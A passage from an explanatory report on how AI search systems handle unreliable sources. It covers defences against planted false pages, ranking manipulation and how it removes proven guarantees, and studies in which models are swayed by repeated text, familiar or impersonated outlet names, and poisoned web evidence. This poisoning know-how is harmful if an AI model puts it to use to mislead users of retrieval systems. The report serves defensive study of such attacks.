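where *e* is about 2.718, *μ* is a constant between 0 and ½, and *δ* is a small positive constant. With 20 pages, four of them planted, and *μ* = 0.25, the limits are about 1.6% and 25%. When these conditions hold, the chance of keeping a planted page falls exponentially as the number of pages grows.

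The first limit is strict, and the proof also assumes that the mistakes are independent. On a contested subject, honest pages do contradict each other, and they tend to do so in groups. But the method may tolerate more than the proof guarantees. In simulations with a 5% chance of a false contradiction, planted pages rarely got through until they made up more than about three of 10 pages, or seven of 20.

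The researchers also tested the system on 100 news questions from a dataset called RealtimeQA. They gave GPT-4o mini ten retrieved pages per question and replaced one with false text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| | No false page | False page ranked first | False page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

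The benefit was smaller on Natural Questions, where a false page in first place lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 58.6% with ordinary retrieval and from 66.0% to 64.2% with ReliabilityRAG. In a separate timing test with two smaller models, the extra steps took less than half a second per question.

### When the ranking is manipulated

The proofs above still hold if a manipulator reaches the top of the ranking, because the system uses rank only to break ties. The manipulator still needs enough pages, which may mean only two or three on a subject with almost no honest coverage.

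Shen and colleagues' method for longer lists depends much more on the ranking. It repeatedly draws two pages at random, favouring higher-ranked ones, and has the model answer from each pair. It then looks for the largest group of answers that don't contradict each other. The experiments used 50 pages and 20 draws, and each page had 0.9 times the weight of the page above it.

Let *η* be the planted pages' share of the total weight. The chance that both pages in a draw are honest is (1 − *η*)². If the second model detects contradictions perfectly, the method works as long as more than half the draws are honest. When (1 − *η*)² is above ½, the chance of getting too few honest draws is at most

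exp(−2*T*((1 − *η*)² − ½)²),

where *T* is the number of draws. With the researchers' settings, this gives:

| Planted pages | Share of weight | Chance that a draw is honest | Upper limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 30 | 11.7% | 78.0% | 4.4% |
| Top 1 | 10.1% | 80.9% | 2.2% |
| Top 2 | 19.1% | 65.5% | 38% |
| Top 3 | 27.2% | 52.9% | 97% |
| Top 4 | 34.6% | 42.8% | No guarantee |

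A manipulator who owned 30 of the 50 pages would do little damage if they all ranked at the bottom, but owning four at the top would remove the guarantee.

Even one planted page at the top did more damage in practice than the table suggests. In an experiment with a smaller model, Mistral-7B, the system included the planted page in its final selection for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, and accuracy was 55.2%. When the page ranked 25th, the system included it for 12.3% of questions and accuracy was 69.0%. When it ranked last, those figures were 0.8% and 71.8%. One likely reason is that only about a quarter of the retrieved pages contained the correct answer, so once the system had dropped irrelevant pages, the planted page had a larger share of the remaining weight.

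Weighting sources by independent ratings would help, because a manipulator can't raise a source's weight just by improving a page's search rank. This would be safer than weighting sources by how much they agree with each other, as RA-RAG does, because colluding sites can inflate those weights.

### Unrated, small and non-English outlets

Unrated sites can make up most of what a search finds. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) collected 2.8 million results from Google's ordinary search and its AI Overviews, but could match MBFC ratings to only 20.8% of the ordinary results and 18.7% of the references in AI Overviews. A system that used those ratings would therefore apply its rule for unrated sites to most results.

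A low weight can be almost as harsh as exclusion. Under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights, a page from an unknown source can score at most 0.35, even if it matches the question perfectly. A page from an established news site ranks higher with a similarity of 0.47. A story from an unrated small-town newspaper would therefore rank below a loosely related one from a national newspaper. AuthGR's bonuses are gentler because they don't lower any page's score.

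Aral and colleagues also found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular sites significantly more often than ordinary search did, and to less popular sites less often. They recommend quotas to bring in a wider range of reliable sources, but a quota would help an unrated newspaper only after somebody had judged it reliable.

Outlets in small languages are at a particular disadvantage. NewsGuard operates in nine countries, and the first additional languages it announced for its chatbot were French, German and Italian. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers, so a ratings company would earn little from covering it.

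Wrongful exclusion is also hard to notice, because readers see only the sources an answer cites. RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, is the country's most widely used news source, but Einarsson and colleagues found that the service's 287 web answers never cited it. In a companion experiment with the same model and questions and almost the same instructions, RÚV received 50 citations. The main differences were how the model listed its citations and a few days between the runs, so the omission probably had nothing to do with RÚV's quality.

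To check whether its searches miss important outlets, an operator could ask local journalists and librarians which outlets matter most, then count how often its searches return them. It could also tell publishers when it excludes or heavily penalizes them, and let them appeal. Aral and colleagues propose a fast appeal process for authoritative sources that AI search consistently cites too rarely.

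Whoever maintains an approved list has a lot of editorial power, even with a fair appeal process. Einarsson and colleagues consider this especially awkward for a public body. They suggest letting users choose which sites or types of source a search may use. This would suit people who already know which sources they trust, but someone who prefers a propaganda site could choose it too.

### Breaking news

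Filters based on past ratings are least useful in the first hours of an event. The only detailed report may come from a local site that nobody has rated, and an allowlist would leave it out until an approved outlet confirmed the story.

A different problem with methods based on agreement is that they can remove accurate new reports. Suppose a minister resigns at noon, and a search at five past finds nine older pages that name her as minister and one new page reporting her resignation. ReliabilityRAG would remove the new page because it contradicts the others, even if it ranked first. To avoid this, the system would need to identify the older pages as accurate when written, and compare only pages published since the event.

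The encouraging figures on source quality may not apply here either. In the study that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes, most of the claims predated the test, so fact-checkers had already published articles about them.

### What companies disclose

NewsGuard publishes the rules for excluding sites from its chatbot. Companies that run general AI search, such as OpenAI, disclose much less about how they choose sources.

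Search companies can also change important policies without telling the public. Aral and colleagues ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of Covid queries with an AI Overview rose from 1% to 66%. Only half of the AI answers to Covid queries showed references, compared with 92% of other AI answers. The researchers link the increase to a change in US government policy in January 2025, but they collected data only in late 2024 and from late August 2025, so they can't show when or why Google made the change.

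Seo and colleagues found that differences between providers explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality, which suggests that a company's search system matters more than which of its models writes the answer. Outsiders can't tell whether a bad citation came from the search results or from the model's choice among them. RÚV's case also shows that an audit of one version of a system may not apply to another.

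Aral and colleagues want governments to require audited reports on which types of site AI search cites, how often its claims lack support and how many complaints it receives. In these reports, operators that filter sources should also give the number of sites they exclude in each language and the number they have restored after an appeal.

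## Whether language models act on reliability information

An operator could pass its ratings to the model along with the pages and let the model weigh each page, rather than enforce the ratings in the search step. Or it could show the model only the outlets' names and rely on what the model learned about them in training. Either way, the operator wouldn't have to write a rule for every case, such as a weak article in a good newspaper. But both approaches work only if the model's answer changes when the source is less reliable.

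An early study gave reason to doubt that language models act on reliability information. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave five models pairs of web passages with conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame raises the risk of cancer. They counted how often each model's answer matched each passage. Adding scientific references to a passage, or making its tone more neutral, made no difference or made it less convincing. Adding an opening line with the question the passage was about made it much more convincing.

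Newer models respond to some signs of credibility. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, a source gained influence by describing a sensible method. Wan and colleagues left out the web addresses, so the models could see how a passage was written but not who had published it. Later experiments have included the publisher, which often makes a large difference.

### Invented sources and repeated claims

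Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and companies. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Each table came from a different invented source, such as a newspaper called Melvidra News Press or a user called @GrantedMortal7505. The model couldn't rely on its own knowledge because the researchers had made up both details.

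They measured a model's preference for the source behind answer A as

P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

If the model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both types of institution to both types of individual. All 13 preferred a claim with a source to one without, and they tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

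This order is a reasonable starting point, but the models applied it to names alone. A manipulator can call a site a "registry" or a "Herald", and a site that imitates local news would probably benefit from its name in the same way.

The sources a model says it trusts don't reliably predict its choices. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference contradicted the one it had shown when choosing between tables.

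Repetition could reverse the order too. The researchers set a government source against social media users in three ways:

| Support for the users' answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

When the table appeared twice, all the models switched from the government source's answer to the users' answer, even if both copies came from the same user. When it appeared only once, they stayed with the government source, although two users disagreed with it. Repeating the text therefore affected the models' choice far more than adding a second user. Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original order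 of preference.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to answer as if the repetition weren't there. The training minimised

0.2 × *D*(*f*(*U*), *g*(*U*)) + 0.8 × *D*(*f*(*U*), *g*(*R*)).

Here *U* is a prompt without repetition and *R* is the same prompt with one table repeated. The original model's answer probabilities are *f*, the copy's are *g*, and *D* measures how far apart they are. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary prompts, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

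This training, together with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction came in tests of a government source against a claim with no source, where the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6 and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training had used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the method also worked on types of source the model hadn't trained on. But the researchers tested it on only one small model, and they acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would also have worked in such a simple setting.

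Chen and colleagues got a different result in SearchGEO, where repeating one institutional page made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash. Several differences in design could explain this. Schuster and colleagues' models saw only three tables, so the repeated one made up two-thirds of the evidence, and they had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first. Gemini received up to ten results per search and wrote a full answer. The repeated page also looked authoritative already, whereas the repeated table came from the least trusted type of source. Gemini 3 Flash is newer than any of Schuster and colleagues' 13 models, and it was the only model in SearchGEO's repetition test. Operators can't count on every model to ignore duplicates, so they should remove duplicate pages before the model reads the results.

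### Familiar names

With real outlets, a model can also use what it learned about them in training. That knowledge is a rough guide at best, since the models Yang and Menczer tested agreed only moderately with human experts about which outlets were credible.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by showing them two versions of the same news story, attributed to different outlets, and asking which met higher journalistic standards. The versions had the same meaning, so a model that judged only the content should not have consistently preferred any outlet. Several models did, especially the larger ones, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets in a similar order.

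The researchers then had the models choose between real articles from AllSides, which covered 3,855 events with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article each. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and models often picked right-leaning stories that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes made them choose left-leaning and centrist articles more often.

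Some preference for Reuters over an unknown site is welcome in a reliability filter, but a manipulator can copy a name much more easily than a newsroom. Khan and colleagues found that models often treated an outlet's name, web address and social media handle alike when these looked similar. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when shown the name, but only 53% of the time when shown the handle @apfactcheck. This suggests that the model relied partly on resemblance to the familiar name. The researchers warn that impersonators could exploit this, though they didn't test any fake outlets. Clones of real newspapers, like Doppelganger's, would be the obvious beneficiaries.

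The same study found that models' preference for a source depended on the topic, which a single site-wide rating can't reflect. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health, but only 19% if they were about computer vision. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most cover many subjects.

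*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up by a different group, examined whether such preferences persist in real web searches and how to reduce them. The researchers had 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers. To separate the effect of the source from that of the item's quality, they compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which.

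These preferences could outweigh quality. The researchers compared pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, they chose it 2% of the time. Part of this gap could reflect other differences between the items, so the researchers also kept the items the same and swapped the site labels. A favoured label raised an item's selection rate in every model and domain, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

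One possible cause is a shortcut learned in training. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose between products labelled with made-up shop names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time when the products were equally good. When it had the better product in half the pairs, they showed no preference. The models already had a preference for Amazon, choosing it over equally good rivals 54–63% of the time, and balanced training removed that too.

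Missing information also made models rely on the source. If a user specified a price and the listing didn't show one, some models assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap. The researchers tried three remedies on five models:

| Remedy | Change in how often models chose the favoured shop |
|---|---|
| Add the same suitable price to both listings | Down by 3 to 28 points |
| Say that the web address has nothing to do with the price | Between 1 point down and 1 point up |
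| Say that the other shop is usually cheap | Down by 7 to 23 points |

The last remedy replaces one assumption with another, and the operator has to know which shop the model is avoiding.

Supplying missing facts about a news site looks more useful than balanced training, which would be the wrong remedy if it taught a model to treat a careful newspaper and a habitual fabricator alike. If a page omits the site's owner or the source of a claim, the operator can look this up and add it to the model's input, so that the model should rely less on the site's name.

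### Recognising a better record and using it

An operator that supplies ratings needs the model both to understand them and to use them. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) tested the two abilities separately. In each of its invented scenarios, two sources disagreed about a fact such as a location or a schedule. One source had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports, and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the records and left everything else unchanged.

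Suppose one source supports answer A and the other supports B. The effect of the swap is

Pr(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − Pr(model chooses B | A's source has the better record).

A model that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked which source had the better record. They also measured how much a model's choices changed when reports came from independent evidence instead of sharing one original record. The table shows seven of the 13 models:

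| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points | 8.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
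| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |

All seven models almost always identified which source had the better record, but only some used this information in their answers. Qwen3.8-27B would do extremely well on a test that asked it to compare two ratings, but the ratings had no effect on its answers.

How much should the swap matter? If the records are a fair guide to accuracy and only two answers are possible, the odds in favour of the better source are

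(7/8 × 4/8) : (1/8 × 4/8) = 7 : 1.

A model that always chose the more likely answer would score 100 points. One that chose each answer in proportion to its probability would choose the better source's answer 87.5% of the time and the other 12.5%, for a score of 75. By this standard, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 used the records too little.

The same calculation shows that relying strongly on a record helps only if the record is true. A model that always follows the better record is right 87.5% of the time. If a manipulator swaps the records, the same model is right only 12.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Of the models in the table, GPT-6 Sol would benefit most from an honest rating, but it would also be the riskiest to give a site's own account of its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that sensitivity to a piece of evidence isn't a measure of correctness.

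They also tested repetition. Repeating one report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by 5.7, and adding a second speaker with separate evidence changed them by 58.7. These results are much closer to what an operator would want than Schuster and colleagues' results, but the prompts included the source of each report. Web pages often don't, so the operator would first have to trace how the reports are connected.

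The researchers then tried to make three Qwen models use the information they already had. Restating the facts about each source just before the decision raised the effect of swapping records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the facts by source made no clear difference. Adding a rule for how to weigh the evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point with all of these changes.

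Some models therefore need more than a score beside each page. The operator should also tell the model what the score means and how much weight to give it, then check that the model follows those instructions.

Asking a model to think about trustworthiness in general seems to help less. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b assessed whether the retrieved documents were trustworthy before revising its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong. Its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

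### Written background checks

A model given only a score can learn that a source is unreliable but not why. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) proposed giving models a short text about each source, covering its owner, funding, political leaning and failed fact checks. He collected 6,709 such texts from MBFC as a standard, then had language models write their own versions, with and without Google searches.

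To see whether the texts helped, he chose 20 questions, half on controversial subjects and half on known falsehoods. For each, he took two documents from Google's first page that disagreed. GPT-4 answered from one document at a time, once with a background check on its source and once without. Eleven researchers in related fields then compared the answers. In 220 comparisons, they preferred the answer with the background check 165 times and the one without it 26 times. They also rated the answers with background checks less misleading, at an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.58 for those without. The experiment recorded the researchers' opinions and didn't score the answers for accuracy.

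*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* reports a larger test on 611 claims for which Google's top results disagreed. The researchers tried using background information about the sources at three stages. They removed documents from sources with poor credibility, added a credibility score to each passage's relevance score, or put the background text into the model's prompt. They found that it could improve the verdicts if the system used it well. About 80% of the claims were false, so a system that rejected every claim would have looked fairly accurate. They therefore also reported a measure that gives the true claims, as a group, the same weight as the false ones.

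The main weakness of generated background checks is that they leave out many facts. Schlichtkrull's best system recovered 26.1% of the facts in MBFC's versions, and later models have barely improved. In *MEDIAREF*, the best result was 29.9%, from GPT-4o mini with retrieved documents, while GPT-5 mini recovered 27.8%. A generated check can contain useful facts that MBFC omitted, but missing a failed fact check or a change of owner could defeat its purpose.

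The texts were least useful for local newspapers. Of 34 texts about local outlets, 71% scored at most 1 out of 3 for informativeness. One said there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact check, which would also be true of a newly registered fake newspaper.

If a model writes background checks from web pages, those pages need checking too. Schlichtkrull describes this regress and concludes that such checks can establish trust only for a user who already trusts some sources. An operator faces the same limit, so it has to start from records that people have verified.

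### What to enforce outside the model

Software should check a page's address before the model reads the page, then give the model the publisher's verified name. Otherwise the model may take a familiar-sounding name as evidence.

The operator should also exclude sites before the model sees their pages, because a warning may come too late. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten AI search agents on planted claims that were increasingly plausible and well supported. Instructions to be careful made the agents check more, but once an agent had adopted a false claim, checking rarely led it to drop the claim. If the operator already knows that a site fabricates stories, removing its pages is safer than showing them to the model with a low score. The operator should remove duplicates and group connected sites at this stage too.

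For the remaining pages, the operator can pass its ratings to the model, as long as they come from its own records and the model can distinguish them from a page's claims about itself. Whenever it changes models, the operator should also run a version of Zhang and colleagues' swap test, giving the model the same conflicting pages twice with the ratings swapped the second time. If the answers don't change, the operator has to use the ratings to rank pages instead.

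The model is better suited than a site rating to judgements that depend on the question and the text. It can decide whether a page answers the question, whether a generally good source knows much about the subject, and whether several reports all quote the same official. It can also tell the user that sources disagree. Models make mistakes on all of these, but a site rating doesn't cover most of these judgements, and a mistake does less harm if a filter has already removed the known fabricators.

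If reliability affects both the ranking and the model's choice of evidence, it may be counted twice. A famous newspaper could rank higher because of its rating, then gain again because the model favors its name. One solution is to hide outlets' names while the model chooses its evidence and restore them for the citations. When Song and colleagues hid web addresses and site names, the models' preferences became weaker but didn't disappear. They didn't test this with news, where hiding the source could remove important information, such as the fact that a claim about a car's safety comes from its manufacturer. The operator could keep that information by replacing the name with a short description, such as "the manufacturer" or "a national newspaper".
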